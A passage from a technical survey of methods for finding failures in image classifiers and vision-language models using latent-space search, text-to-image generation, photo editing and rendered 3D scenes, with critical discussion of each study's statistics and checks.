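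To choose the settings, the program calculates how strongly each one affects the classifier's logit for the correct class, averaged over ten slightly noisy copies of the picture's settings. It keeps the 15 most influential settings in each early or middle layer and the top five in each of the finest layers. It then moves each of these by a fixed amount, large enough to visibly alter the picture, in the direction that should lower the logit. If the logit falls by more than 40%, a vision-language model receives the original picture, the new one and a map of the difference between them. A majority vote over several such comparisons decides whether the changed feature is relevant to the task.

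What counts as a failure depends on that judgement:

- **Irrelevant features.** If the classifier looks for glasses and only the eyebrows have changed, the correct answer must be the same as before. The large fall in the logit is itself the failure.
- **Relevant features.** If the glasses have changed, the correct answer may have changed too. The program adjusts the setting until the classifier's answer flips, and the vision-language model gives the new picture a fresh label.

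Detect therefore uses the seed's label only where there is a reason to think it still applies. The reliability of that reason depends on the vision-language model, which Chen and colleagues chose by comparing several models' answers with those of 69 people to 1,069 questions. Judging relevance was harder for the models than relabelling pictures.

The rule for irrelevant features is much looser than the definition of a true failure used here, because it doesn't require the classifier's answer to change. In a yes-or-no task, a logit of 5 corresponds to a probability of 99.3%. If the logit falls by 40%, to 3, the probability is still 95.3%. This fall is a useful clue about what the classifier relies on, but a user would see the same correct answer.

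In a comparison on 50 faces, Detect took about 1.3 seconds to find a picture near the point where the classifier's decision about glasses changes, while Mimicry took 97 seconds. Detect's pixel changes were about a third as large as Mimicry's. On cars, Chen and colleagues used a simpler version of Detect without the vision-language model. It was again faster, but Mimicry's pictures were closer to the point where the decision changes. The car detector may be robust enough that only broad changes affect it, and those are hard to make by changing one setting.

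### Gradients through a diffusion model

HyNeA, by Weissl and colleagues, uses gradients to steer a diffusion model. It adapts ControlNet, an existing method that attaches a trainable copy of parts of a diffusion model to the original. The original's weights stay fixed. The copy's outputs pass through connecting layers whose weights start at zero, so at first it has no effect. ControlNet normally learns from thousands of pictures paired with instructions, such as outlines to fill in. HyNeA needs no such collection, because it trains the copy afresh for every test:

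1. The diffusion model draws a picture of the chosen class from random noise, and the classifier confirms the class.
2. The program picks a wrong class as the target and feeds the classifier's output into the copy as its instruction.
3. It draws the picture again and computes a loss, which is the pixel distance from the first picture plus the cross-entropy for the target class. Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives the target, so it shrinks as the classifier moves towards the wrong answer.
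4. It traces the loss back through the classifier and every denoising step, and adjusts the weights of the copy and its connections.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until the classifier is wrong.

The researchers compared HyNeA with Mimicry and GIFTbench on three ImageNet classifiers. The table gives the range of averages across the classifiers, followed by the results of a human study.

| | HyNeA | Mimicry | GIFTbench |
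|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier evaluations per test | 17 to 25 | 2,485 to 2,529 | 282 to 700 |
| Seconds per test | 64 to 98 | 109 to 121 | 190 to 213 |
| Label preservation | 0.79 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Realism, from 0 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Images judged | 20 | 20 | 4 |

HyNeA needs about 25 evaluations for two of the classifiers, around 1% of what Mimicry needs, because it uses the gradient to change the picture. The reduction in time is much smaller, since each evaluation requires backpropagation through the whole diffusion process. On faces, HyNeA took 221 seconds and Mimicry took 52, but Mimicry almost never succeeded. Mimicry had no target class there because the face generator does not take labels such as "smiling".

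The human study was small, with eleven people rating one set of images and nine rating another. Their agreement was only fair, at 0.34 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With 20 images per method, one image shifts a score by up to five percentage points. The gap between HyNeA and Mimicry is too large to be explained by such a shift, but Mimicry ran with HyNeA's loss instead of its own objectives, which may have hurt its results.

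GIFTbench's score is very unreliable because it comes from only four images. Maryam and colleagues had many more images for the same two classes. With the diffusion model and the larger step, 109 of their 160 failures (68%) were true failures. The two studies used different classifiers and asked the question differently, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but 68% is a better estimate of what GIFTbench can do than 46%.

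Weissl and colleagues also give a reason to distrust GIFTbench's search. A diffusion model learns to start from random noise in which every number has a variance of 1, but each mutation adds a little more variance. Stable Diffusion's code has 16,384 numbers, so the sum of their squares is normally close to 16,384. Only one code in a hundred has a sum above about 16,800, which is 2.6% higher. A small rise in variance is enough to push the sum past that mark, even if each number stays within its permitted range. In the researchers' simulation, more than half the codes had passed it after 28 rounds, the average length of their ImageNet searches. The fitness score does not penalise badly drawn pictures, so the search can raise its score by exploiting the generator's mistakes.

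An unusual code can still produce a valid image. With the larger step, Maryam and colleagues' assessors accepted 94% of the diffusion model's failing teddy bear images and all of its pizza images as valid, although those searches were shorter, at about 7 and 13 rounds.

### Hidden pixel patterns

The main objection to searching a generator is that the visible change may not be what causes the error. Suppose HyNeA darkens the crust of a pizza and the classifier labels the new image "pie". The image may also contain a pattern too faint for a person to notice, like those produced by ordinary pixel attacks. If that pattern caused the misclassification, it is still a true failure, because the image is valid and still shows a pizza. But a tester who blames the dark crust will be wrong, and will have found a kind of failure that pixel attacks already find with much less effort.

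A search has more room to find such patterns when it can adjust more numbers. BigGAN's code has 128 numbers, so small changes to it can move the picture in at most 128 independent directions, out of 150,528 for a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels. If those directions were unrelated to the classifier's weak points, the best small change they allow would be about 3% as effective as the best pixel change of the same size, since √(128/150,528) is about 0.03. HyNeA can adjust many more numbers because it trains a copy of large parts of a diffusion model.

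HyNeA's loss also favours hidden patterns. Like many ordinary targeted attacks, it rewards a wrong answer and penalises pixel distance. The main difference is that the change has to pass through a generator. The label preservation score of 0.79 is not evidence against hidden patterns, because they would preserve the label too. The images did change visibly, with an average structural similarity to the originals of 0.74 to 0.78, but this does not show that the visible changes caused the wrong answers.

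An earlier paper, *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models* (2020), gives some support to each side. It reports that gradient search in latent space finds changes that look smaller to a person than those found by an earlier GAN search, which fits the objection. It also reports that a classifier's robustness to latent changes is associated with its accuracy on ordinary pictures. That would be surprising if the search found only pixel patterns, because a very accurate network can still have no resistance to pixel attacks.

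Three checks could separate the explanations:

- **Transfer.** The tester shows the failing pictures to other models. A pattern tuned to one network should work less well on a network of a different design, whereas a confusing crust may fool several. Some pixel patterns do transfer, so the test needs ordinary pixel attacks for comparison.
- **Filtering.** The tester blurs or compresses the picture enough to remove faint detail but not the visible change, and does the same to the seed. If the classifier still gets only the changed picture wrong, a hidden pattern is unlikely to be the cause.
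- **Restricting layers.** The search may change only the generator's early layers, which have little direct influence on single pixels.

Dunn and colleagues came closest to running these checks in 2021, when they changed only BigGAN's first six layers and tested pixel-robust models on the resulting images. The models did worse on these images than on pixel attacks, but this is only weak evidence against hidden patterns because there was no ordinary network for comparison.

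None of the newer papers on GIFTbench, Detect, HyNeA, truncation or anchors reports a transfer test. Duan and colleagues used pairs of models in one experiment, but they counted a failure only when the two disagreed, so they missed pictures that fooled both in the same way. None of the five papers filtered out fine detail either. Merabishvili and colleagues applied a similarity check, but it rejects pictures that differ too much from their source, so a picture with a hidden pattern would easily pass. Their program can limit truncation and mixing to chosen layers, but they did not compare failures with and without the limit.

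The objection applies more strongly to some of these methods than to others. The anchor method makes pictures without using the classifier, so it cannot tune a pattern to the classifier. GIFTbench uses only the classifier's outputs and changes its codes at random, which makes a finely tuned pattern harder to find. Detect uses gradients to choose a setting but then moves it by a fixed, visible amount. However, many of its irrelevant settings were in StyleGAN's later layers, where a visible change and a fine pattern are hard to tell apart.

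The objection applies most strongly to HyNeA, and a transfer test would be easy to run. Weissl and colleagues already have 100 pictures for each of three ImageNet classifiers with different designs, so showing each set to the other two classifiers would take only 600 evaluations.

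## Failures found by describing images in words

With a text-to-image model, the tester can describe the intended change in the prompt, whereas a search of a latent space produces a failing picture whose cause the tester has to guess. If the vision model makes more errors on pictures of "a fly on a flower" than on pictures of "a fly", the extra words summarise the failure in terms a developer can understand. The pictures are generated without using the vision model, so they could contain a hidden pixel pattern tuned to it only by chance. The main risk is that the generator may leave out something in the prompt or add something else.

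### From failing pictures to a description

Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, built a pipeline that converts images to text and text back to images. It generates the images with Imagen, a text-to-image model, and describes them with Flamingo, a captioning model. The main model tested was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

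1. Imagen draws many pictures from a plain prompt, such as "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)". The share that the classifier gets wrong is the baseline failure rate. An answer counts as wrong only if the classifier's top three guesses include neither the correct class nor a close relative of it.
2. The program sorts the failures by the wrong answer, then groups pictures that have similar features inside a trained network.
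3. Flamingo describes the pictures in each group in short sentences, and the program combines the sentences that best fit the whole group.
4. Imagen draws new pictures from this description. The description counts as a finding only if the classifier fails on them more often than on the baseline pictures.
5. The program shortens the description by testing each sentence separately and dropping adjectives.

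The fourth step tests the description on pictures that were not used to produce it, so the method does more than caption errors. The table shows how often the classifier gave one particular wrong answer that the researchers chose by hand.

| Correct class | Wrong answer | Added words | Plain prompt | With added words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly | Bee | "it is on a flower" | 0.0014% | 0.72% |
| Crayfish | Chain-link fence | "it is in a net" | 0.00047% | 1.73% |
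| Persian cat | Snow leopard | "the background is green" | 0.00022% | 0.0032% |

The program kept generating pictures until 20 had received the chosen wrong answer, which took 9.1 million pictures for the plain cat prompt. Because each rate is based on only 20 failures, chance could make a ratio wrong by a factor of nearly two, but all three increases are much larger. The errors also occurred with a generator other than Imagen. The classifier mistook none of DALL·E 2's 30 pictures of flies for bees, but it mistook nine of 30 when the prompt put the flies on flowers. The classifier also made some of the errors on photographs from an image search.

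The pipeline can miss a better description. The researchers themselves tried Persian cats walking in snow, and the classifier mistook these for snow leopards five times as often as it did cats on a green background. The program had not suggested snow, presumably because Imagen seldom puts a cat in snow unless the prompt mentions it.

To make a larger collection, the team used Flamingo to caption the 7,500 photographs in ImageNet-A and Imagen to generate up to a thousand pictures for each caption. They kept 12,332 pictures that fooled a ResNet-50 and 9,536 that fooled a vision transformer. A second ResNet, trained from a different random start, failed on 78% of the first set, and a second transformer failed on 77% of the second set. Three models pretrained on a larger photo collection failed on 39% to 61%. The recent papers on latent search lack this kind of transfer test.

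Wrong labels could also make models agree, since every good classifier will be marked wrong on a lemon labelled as a saltshaker. Imagen drew such a picture when the caption mentioned a lemon slice on the side of the shaker. In a check of 2,000 pictures, it drew the wrong class in 3.95% and an object from the wrong family in 1.45%. These rates are low, but they cover all pictures. The paper gives no error rate for the failures that the program keeps, which could be higher. For example, if a classifier fails on 4% of correctly drawn pictures and on every picture from the wrong family, about 27% of its recorded failures would be the generator's mistakes.

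### Editing the caption of a photograph

Two images that Imagen generates from different prompts differ in every detail, so only an average over many images can show the effect of the flower. *LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) instead edits real photographs, so each test image can be compared with its original.

The program first captions the photograph with a model called BLIP-2. A small language model, fine-tuned on about 600 examples that GPT-3.5 wrote, then changes one aspect of the caption: the subject, another object, an adjective, the background, or the kind of picture, such as photograph or painting. A filter removes edits too close in meaning to the class name.

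Stable Diffusion then edits the photograph to match the new caption. The program finds the noise from which the diffusion model would reproduce the original, then runs the model from that noise with the new caption. For part of this process it reuses the original's attention maps, which link parts of the picture to one another and to words. More reuse preserves more of the photograph but allows less change, so the program tries several settings. It checks the results with CLIP, a model that converts pictures and text into comparable lists of numbers, and keeps an edit if the picture's numbers have changed in roughly the same direction as the caption's.

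Prabhu and colleagues used 15 ImageNet classes for which models rely heavily on context and produced 781 edited images. The last column of the table is an estimate based on their human study, which is explained below.

| Model | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on edits | Drop in points | Drop expected from wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 74.0% | 5.8 | 4.0 |
| ViT-B (transformer) | 85.4% | 79.0% | 6.4 | 4.3 |
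| ConvNeXt | 85.4% | 81.2% | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| CLIP | 56.3% | 48.3% | 8.0 | 2.8 |

Redrawing the photographs without changing the caption moved top-choice accuracy by at most 0.4 points, so redrawing itself does not explain the drops, but wrong labels might. Fifteen people judged 50 of the edited images and found the original label still plausible for 95% of them. If the models correctly stop giving the old label to the other 5%, their scores fall by the amounts in the last column. That would account for all of ConvNeXt's drop and about two thirds of the drop for ResNet-50 and ViT-B, but only a third of CLIP's. The estimate is rough, because 5% of 50 images is only two or three images. Prabhu and colleagues consider such mistakes too rare to matter much, but even rare mistakes can matter when the drops are this small.

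The individual edits may be more useful than the averages. In one photograph of a dog sled, the program replaced the huskies with schnauzers, and the ResNet-50 no longer recognised the sled. Few testers would think to check whether the dogs' breed mattered. Of the five kinds of edit, background changes affected the models' confidence most.

### Choosing which descriptions to try

Other work from the same period differs mainly in how it chooses the words. In *Dataset Interfaces* (2023), Vendrow and colleagues generated pictures from variations that people had written. Metzen and colleagues (2023) searched systematically through combinations of attributes for rare groups of pictures on which a classifier does badly. Five attributes with five values each give 3,125 combinations to draw and classify. To reduce the number, they used combinatorial testing, which covers small groups of values, such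 as every pair, without trying every full combination. In this example, 25 well-chosen descriptions contain every pair.

A tester can check some classifiers with sentences instead of images. In *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models Using Language*, Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers on CLIP embeddings of images and then gave them CLIP embeddings of sentences. To measure how much the ocean influences the answer "waterbird", they compared the classifier's outputs for sentences that mention a species on the ocean with its outputs for sentences that mention only the species. The method takes little effort, but it works only for classifiers built on a model that represents images and text in the same space.

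ImageNet-D, which followed in 2024, is a fixed set of generated images selected because they are hard for existing models and then checked by people. The newest method of this kind generates a new set for each benchmark and uses a detector instead of people to check the images.

### Plausible captions and harder pictures

Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale (2026), in *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone*, published in November 2026, look for pictures that lie between tiny pixel changes and entirely different kinds of image, such as sketches. Their program takes a labelled test set and builds up each new picture over three rounds:

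1. The first caption is a template, such as "a photo of a dragonfly".
2. GPT-6 Luna, a language model, proposes ten new captions. Each adds another thing to the scene, changes the object's appearance or changes the setting. The class name has to stay, and the result has to remain a photograph.
3. A second language model, Llama 3.1-8B, calculates each caption's perplexity, and the program discards any caption that scores 80 or more.
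4. The generator SDXL draws one picture for each remaining caption.
5. An object detector, OWL-ViT, looks for the dragonfly, and the program discards pictures in which it finds none.
6. A fairly weak classifier, ResNet-50, scores the rest. The caption of the picture with the highest loss becomes the starting point for the next round, which must keep all earlier additions.

Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. For a caption of *n* words, it is

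exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁))

where p is the probability that the model gives each word after reading the previous ones. A perplexity of 80 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among 80 equally likely words. The limit removes garbled captions, while the accumulation of additions makes the pictures harder.

A fluent caption can still describe an absurd scene. In the paper's example, the dragonfly ends up perched on a porcelain teacup and surrounded by tiny orbiting planets, in front of a blurred pond. The instructions to GPT-6 Luna specify physically plausible edits only in the first round. In later rounds, they specify a "highly distinct element" that will distract from the object.

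For classification, the method uses only the labels of the source photographs, because the first caption is the same for every photograph of a dragonfly. It is therefore closer to the method of Wiles and colleagues than to editing a photograph. For questions about images, the program starts from a human-written caption of the photograph. It uses only questions whose answer is a physical object, so that the detector can check for that object.

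The team generated more than 700,000 pictures from seven datasets and tested two groups of models. The classifiers include ConvNeXt, DINOv2, EVA-02, CLIP and SigLIP, all several years old. The other group is eight vision-language models, which answer written questions about a picture, from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral, InternVL, Muse, Phi and MiniCPM families. This group is more recent but includes no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google's Gemini line.

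Accuracy fell by about 45% for classifiers and 23% for vision-language models, but the paper does not say whether these are percentage points or shares of the original accuracy. In one comparison on ImageNet, four classifiers averaged 77.0% accuracy after the first round, 49.5% after the second and 24.0% after the third. Another comparison, apparently with the same settings, reports 31.6% for the third round, so the exact numbers are unreliable. For the classes in ImageNet-D, models averaged 19.7% accuracy on that benchmark and 11.8% on the new pictures after three rounds.

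Images that SDXL generated from the unaltered template were about as easy to classify as real photographs, so generated images are not hard in themselves. Neither adversarial training nor two methods designed for distribution shifts made a ResNet-50 significantly more accurate on the new images. The adversarial training result fits the earlier evidence that robustness to pixel changes carries over poorly to changes in the scene.

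#### Shared weaknesses

Sivakumar and colleagues repeated the search with six classifiers in the last step and looked for the additions that were hardest for all six. A hot-air balloon ranked first, with 569 pictures. Three models not used in the search scored 11.9 points lower on these pictures than on other versions from the same source and round. A telephone booth lowered accuracy by 9.4 points, while a room, a chandelier and a ceiling each lowered it by two to three. The paper also lists additions that the search tended not to select, such as a salt flat, which raised accuracy by 8.3 points. The figures for these additions are unreliable because each is based on only one or two pictures.

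"Balloon" is itself an ImageNet class, so a classifier that must give one answer for a picture of a dragonfly and a balloon may reasonably choose the balloon. This explains the balloon result more simply than a shared blind spot does. In a separate test on 268 photographs, adding another object to the scene lowered accuracy almost as much as all the kinds of edit combined. Changing the main object's appearance or setting lowered it less. Many of the failures may therefore be disagreements about which object to name rather than true errors.

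#### The human check

Seven people looked at 699 pictures that the detector had not yet filtered. For each picture, they could say that it showed the labelled object, the object the model named, both or neither. The paper reports only how often people agreed with the detector. It doesn't give the number of "both" answers, which would have shown how often the model had correctly named another object in the picture.

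The detector and the people agreed on 521 pictures. The detector rejected 99 pictures in which people saw the object and accepted 79 in which they did not. The paper gives a summary figure of 84%, labelled recall in the text (the share of pictures with the object that the detector accepted) and precision in a caption (the share of accepted pictures that contain the object). The share of accepted pictures that lack the object is 16% if the figure is precision and 13% if it is recall.

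The search makes this problem worse because a picture without a dragonfly will usually have a very high loss for "dragonfly", so the program is likely to choose it as the hardest. The chosen picture's caption then becomes the basis for the next round. With five accepted pictures to choose from and a 16% error rate, there is a 58% chance that at least one lacks the object, if the errors are independent. It is unclear how much this affects the reported accuracies, because the datasets contain five or six pictures per source photograph in each round, while the published procedure keeps one. The models probably have trouble with crowded and unusual scenes, but a drop of 45% overstates how much.

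### Images that contradict expectation

Testers of vision-language models often edit a picture so that the usual answer to a question about it becomes wrong. If a model says that a bird pictured with three legs has two, it may be relying on what it learned about birds rather than on the picture.

*Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu et al., 2026) introduced PriVE-Bench, which has 1,469 altered images. Some lack an expected part or show the wrong number of parts. Others show altered logos or everyday objects with unusual features. A medical group contains brain scans whose tumour region comes from a different type of scan. Each question about the images has one answer that fits the picture and another that fits the usual expectation.

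GPT-5 answered 78.3% of questions correctly on the original images. On the altered ones, it answered 46.7% correctly and gave the expected but wrong answer 51.3% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 70.7% to 46.6%, and the open models' accuracy fell to between 27.5% and 40.3%. Enlarging or cropping to the relevant region raised the two closed models' accuracy by up to 11.8 points, but barely changed or lowered the open models' accuracy. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 both date from 2025, so newer models may do better. The prompts mention the usual fact before asking the question, which makes the test harder than an ordinary conversation.

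A failed edit would produce the same pattern of errors. If the image editor was supposed to add a third leg but left the bird with two, a model that answers "two" is correct but will be scored as having ignored the picture. Sun and colleagues filtered their images and acknowledge that artefacts may remain.

Wang, Wu and colleagues show in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (October 2026) how many images a strict filter removes. They used Gemini to edit pictures for five tasks. Two people who did not know the intended answer then answered the same multiple-choice question as the models. The team kept an image only if both people chose the intended answer and found it clear and realistic.

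| Task | Candidates | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of a traffic sign | 133 | 120 | 90.2% |
| Colour of an animal | 135 | 120 | 88.9% |
| Direction an object faces | 158 | 80 | 50.6% |
| Position of one object relative to another | 208 | 80 | 38.5% |
| Number of an animal's legs | 302 | 110 | 36.4% |
| All tasks | 936 | 510 | 54.5% |

Images could also be rejected for blur or a visible editing boundary, so not every rejected image had the wrong answer. But acceptance rates are lowest where the change conflicts most with an object's usual form or arrangement. The generator apparently has some of the same biases as the models being tested. Without human checks, a counting test could mostly measure the image editor's errors. In PriVE-Bench, too, counting had the highest rate of expected but wrong answers, averaging 77.9% across the models.

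The errors persisted when Wang and colleagues used only accepted images. They also had Gemini redraw the ordinary images to give both groups similar artefacts. They then tried in-context learning, which puts solved examples in the prompt without retraining the model. Sixteen examples raised the accuracy of the largest model, Qwen3-VL 235B, by 27.2 points on the altered images and 2.9 points on the ordinary ones. Models of about 30 billion parameters from five families gained between 9.7 and 30.3 points on the two groups combined.

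This suggests that the models could often get the correct answer from the image but gave the expected one instead. The evidence is weaker for the direction task, where all the altered objects face up or down and none of the ordinary ones do. The examples may have helped only by showing that "up" and "down" are possible answers. In the counting task, Qwen3-VL 235B also became 6.3 points less accurate on ordinary animals, so part of its gain may come from a greater tendency to give unusual numbers.

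### Testing a model's explanation

A model's explanation of its answer can also suggest what to change in a test image. Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025), in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, asked a vision-language model a question and had it explain its answer. A language model picked a visible feature from the explanation, and an image editor altered that feature. They then asked the original question again, and a language model judged whether the new answer and explanation fitted the edited picture. On 120 examples, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, passed 67% of the tests.

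The 2025 version required the new explanation to reflect the change. This is too strict when other evidence supports the same answer. For example, a car without headlights is still recognisable by its tyres and windscreen. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues, 2026) accepts an unchanged answer in such cases, provided that the explanation no longer cites the removed feature. In one clear failure, the model still mentioned a racket's strings after the editor had replaced them with a solid surface.

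The new version has 300 pairs of images and questions about everyday scenes, driving and spatial relations. Gemini 2.5 Flash again scored highest, at 0.60, and the other five models scored between 0.44 and 0.57. Two people also judged 128 of the edits. They agreed on 88 of the 100 tests that both could score, and the automatic judge's verdict matched theirs on 83 of those 88.

### Edits that change more than the tester asked

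An image-editing model may make the requested change and also alter something else. When Prabhu and colleagues changed "woman" to "lifeguard" in a caption, the diffusion model also made the person muscular and altered their apparent gender. Changing "people" to "athletes" altered apparent race. If a classifier then failed, the tester might blame the occupation when the person's build had caused the failure. Another edit replaced a typewriter with a stapler in a picture labelled "space bar", which removed the labelled object.

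The 2026 version of the explanation-driven test checks for such side effects. The program marks the region that should change, lines up the two pictures, and measures the share of pixels that changed inside and outside the region. It accepts the edit if more than 10% changed inside and less than 30% outside. These limits are loose. If the region covers a tenth of the picture, an edit can pass after changing just over 1% of the whole picture inside the region and almost 27% outside it. Even so, the check's verdicts on the 128 edits matched one annotator's in 90% of cases and the other's in 95%. But pixel counts cannot detect a small unintended change that matters, such as a different facial expression.

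### Filters related to the model under test

Automatic filters save human work, but they can share weaknesses with the models they help to test. LANCE used CLIP to choose which edited images to keep, and CLIP was also one of the four models tested. The filter may have removed images that CLIP handles poorly, which would make the test too easy for it. Even so, CLIP's performance dropped the most of the four.

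The detector in the Goldilocks study raises a similar problem. It rejected between 16% and 19% of the pictures in which people could see the labelled object, depending on what the 84% means. A classifier may also miss a dragonfly that the detector misses, so the rejected pictures could include some of the best tests. OWL-ViT, CLIP and SigLIP were all trained on pictures and their captions, which makes them more likely to miss the same objects.

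Using a judge from the same family as the tested model can also affect the score. In the 2025 explanation-driven test, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.674 when Gemini 2.5 Pro selected the features and judged the answers, but 0.555 when Qwen3-235B did both with the same image editor. Switching the editor changed the score by at most 0.03. Gemini 2.5 Pro may give higher scores only to its own family, or to every model. Ding and colleagues compared the two judges on only one model, so their results cannot show which is true.

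### What words leave out

Some failures are hard to describe. Wiles and colleagues show a crayfish that the ResNet-50 classified as a chain-link fence, for a reason obvious to a viewer. Flamingo's caption mentions the animal's colour, its two antennae and the direction it faces, but this is not enough to produce another picture with the same problem. Dunn and colleagues had similarly found no pattern they could name in their failing pictures for EfficientNet. A caption-based method would probably miss such failures, but a latent search can find them even if nobody can explain them.

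Even a successful description can be very incomplete. Adding a flower made the ResNet-50 about 500 times more likely to call a fly a bee, but it still made this mistake on fewer than one in a hundred of those pictures. Whether it fails must depend mostly on details the description omits, such as the fly's size or the angle of view.

The generator fills in details that the description leaves out, and it can do so in different proportions from those in real life. Of 100 generated crayfish that Wiles and colleagues inspected, nine were blue, although only about one in 10,000 real crayfish is. A classifier that has trouble with blue crayfish would therefore appear to have trouble with crayfish in general. Imagen's pictures can also be too typical. The ResNet-50 failed on 0.48% of Imagen's plain pictures of flies but on 8% of the flies in ImageNet's test photographs. A failure rate measured on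 generated pictures is therefore a poor estimate of how often the model will fail in use.

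## Rendered scenes and driving simulators

A renderer is a program that calculates a picture from an exact description of a scene, as a video game does. It draws exactly the objects in that description, whereas text-to-image models sometimes omit requested objects or add unwanted ones. The tester also knows the exact pose, lighting and background, and can change one without changing the others. *PUG* (2023), which introduces several sets of rendered test images, gives the example of a classifier that recognises an elephant on a road but not in a museum. Since the elephant is identical in both pictures, the change of background must have caused the error.

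### Searching a scene's settings

An object in a rendered scene is usually a mesh, a surface of small triangles with a picture called a texture wrapped around it. Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, describe a scene by the corners of the mesh, the texture, the background, the camera settings and the lights. To change the object's pose, their program moves each corner *v* to

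v′ = R_yaw R_pitch R_roll v + t

The three matrices turn the object about its vertical axis (yaw), tip it forwards or backwards (pitch) and tip it sideways (roll). The vector *t* then shifts it. A pose is six numbers (three angles and three distances), and the program searches for poses that give a chosen wrong class the highest softmax value.

Alcorn and colleagues compared three ways to search:

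- **Random search** tries poses at random. It produced the chosen wrong class in a median of 78% of trials.
- **Finite differences** move each number slightly up and down, render both pictures, and estimate from the difference which way to go. This raised the median to 92%.
- **A differentiable renderer** lets the program calculate that direction without the extra pictures. It reached only 32%. The renderer they used gave approximate directions, which proved noisy, and it also drew lower-quality pictures, so the comparison is not quite fair.

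Finite differences are cheap here because a pose has so few numbers. They would be very slow for a mesh with thousands of corners, where a good differentiable renderer is more useful. Liu, Tao and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls*, built one that handles more than 100,000 variables. It relies on the chain rule:

∂C/∂U = ∂C/∂I · ∂I/∂U

Here C is a function that falls as the classifier becomes more wrong, I is the image, and U is the list of lighting settings. An ordinary pixel attack already calculates the first factor, and the renderer supplies the second. To keep the second factor simple, Liu and colleagues assume matt surfaces, distant lamps and light that bounces only once. They build the lighting from smooth patterns, which rules out unnatural speckles of light. Under one such lighting, a classifier assigned 28% to "miniskirt" and 21% to the correct answer, "t-shirt".

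Liu and colleagues also moved the corners of the mesh by tiny amounts. Alcorn and colleagues object that this has much the same effect as repainting the object's texture. If so, the search may find patterns as fine as those of a pixel attack. A search over only the six numbers that set the object's pose can hardly produce such patterns, so the failures it finds are more likely to come from the visible change in pose.

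### Familiar objects in unusual poses

Alcorn and colleagues bought about 100 3D models and kept the 30 most realistic, all of things found in traffic, such as school buses and traffic lights. They first rendered each object upright from 36 ordinary views. Inception-v3, a classifier with 77% accuracy on ImageNet, labelled 83% of these pictures correctly, so rendering the objects did little to reduce accuracy. When they chose poses at random, the median accuracy across the 30 objects was 3.09%.

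This figure makes the weakness look worse than it would be on a road. Judging by the ranges in the paper, the object was farther from the camera in at least 70% of the random poses than in any ordinary view, so many objects must have been small as well as tilted. A renderer also guarantees only that a bus is in the scene, not that a person could recognise it from directly below or from far away. Alcorn and colleagues call classifying arbitrary poses an "ill-posed task". Rendering reduces the oracle problem compared with using a generator, but does not eliminate it.

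They also took poses from the few that the classifier got right in the random search and changed one number at a time. In the median case, a turn of about 8 to 10 degrees caused an error, as did a 5.4% change in the object's size in the picture. Many of these starting poses were probably close to an error already. The classifier may tolerate much larger turns of an upright bus seen from the front.

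AlexNet and ResNet-50 also misclassified nearly all the poses that Inception-v3 confidently got wrong, with median rates of 99.9% and 99.4%. But AlexNet misclassified 99.7% of random poses of the same objects too, so these rates are weaker evidence of a shared fault than they seem. The wrong labels are more informative, because ResNet-50 gave the same wrong label as Inception-v3 in 27.7% of its errors, far more than chance would produce with 1,000 classes.

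### One factor at a time

The largest test in *PUG* for existing classifiers has 88,328 pictures of 724 objects from 151 ImageNet classes. The researchers made the pictures with Unreal Engine, a commercial game engine, and varied one factor at a time. The table gives accuracy in per cent for five of the models.

| Model | ImageNet | Yaw | Pitch | Roll | Size | Texture | Light | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
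| ResNet-50 | 81.5 | 38.0 | 23.6 | 22.9 | 35.7 | 27.0 | 13.6 | 29.5 |
| ViT-Large | 85.8 | 52.4 | 30.4 | 28.4 | 46.4 | 42.9 | 8.9 | 34.6 |
| Swin | 83.6 | 56.9 | 35.3 | 34.2 | 52.9 | 40.1 | 19.1 | 42.0 |
| DINOv2 | 84.5 | 47.5 | 28.8 | 28.5 | 43.1 | 35.0 | 6.1 | 30.9 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 72.8 | 51.8 | 29.0 | 26.4 | 50.6 | 41.1 | 4.3 | 33.0 |

Tipping an object lowered every model's accuracy by at least 14 points more than turning it on the spot did. This makes sense, because people photograph cars from all sides but rarely upside down. Accuracy on ImageNet poorly predicted accuracy on these images.

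The low scores throughout the table are harder to interpret because it has no column for an unaltered scene. Even for yaw, accuracy is 21 to 44 points below the ImageNet figure, and some of the loss may come from the rendered objects or the default setting rather than from the factor being varied.

Light is by far the most harmful factor in *PUG*, but among the least harmful in a larger test. Galella, Wehrheim and colleagues (2026), in *MAPS*, collected 2,618 meshes from 560 ImageNet classes and built a program that varies nine settings of the camera, light and background together. They tested 20 classifiers on meshes from 100 of the classes, with 5,000 random scenes per mesh. For each classifier and mesh, they fitted a regression that predicts the lead of the correct class from the scene's settings:

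y = z_correct − max z_i, taken over every other class *i*

Here z is a logit, so a negative *y* means a wrong answer. Camera distance had the strongest effect on average, and very high or low camera angles were especially harmful. Distance and angle were among the top three factors for every model.

The two tests probably give different results for light because they use different ranges. Galella and colleagues express each effect relative to how much the setting varied in their scenes, and such a ranking holds only for the ranges that the tester chose. A wider range of brightness, for example, would have made light look more important.

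The regression can also include the joint effect of two settings, which tests that change one factor at a time miss. In *3DB*, Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) found that a classifier usually recognised an orange shown at double size, but failed when an orange of that size appeared against one sunlit mountain scene.

### From rendered failures to real objects

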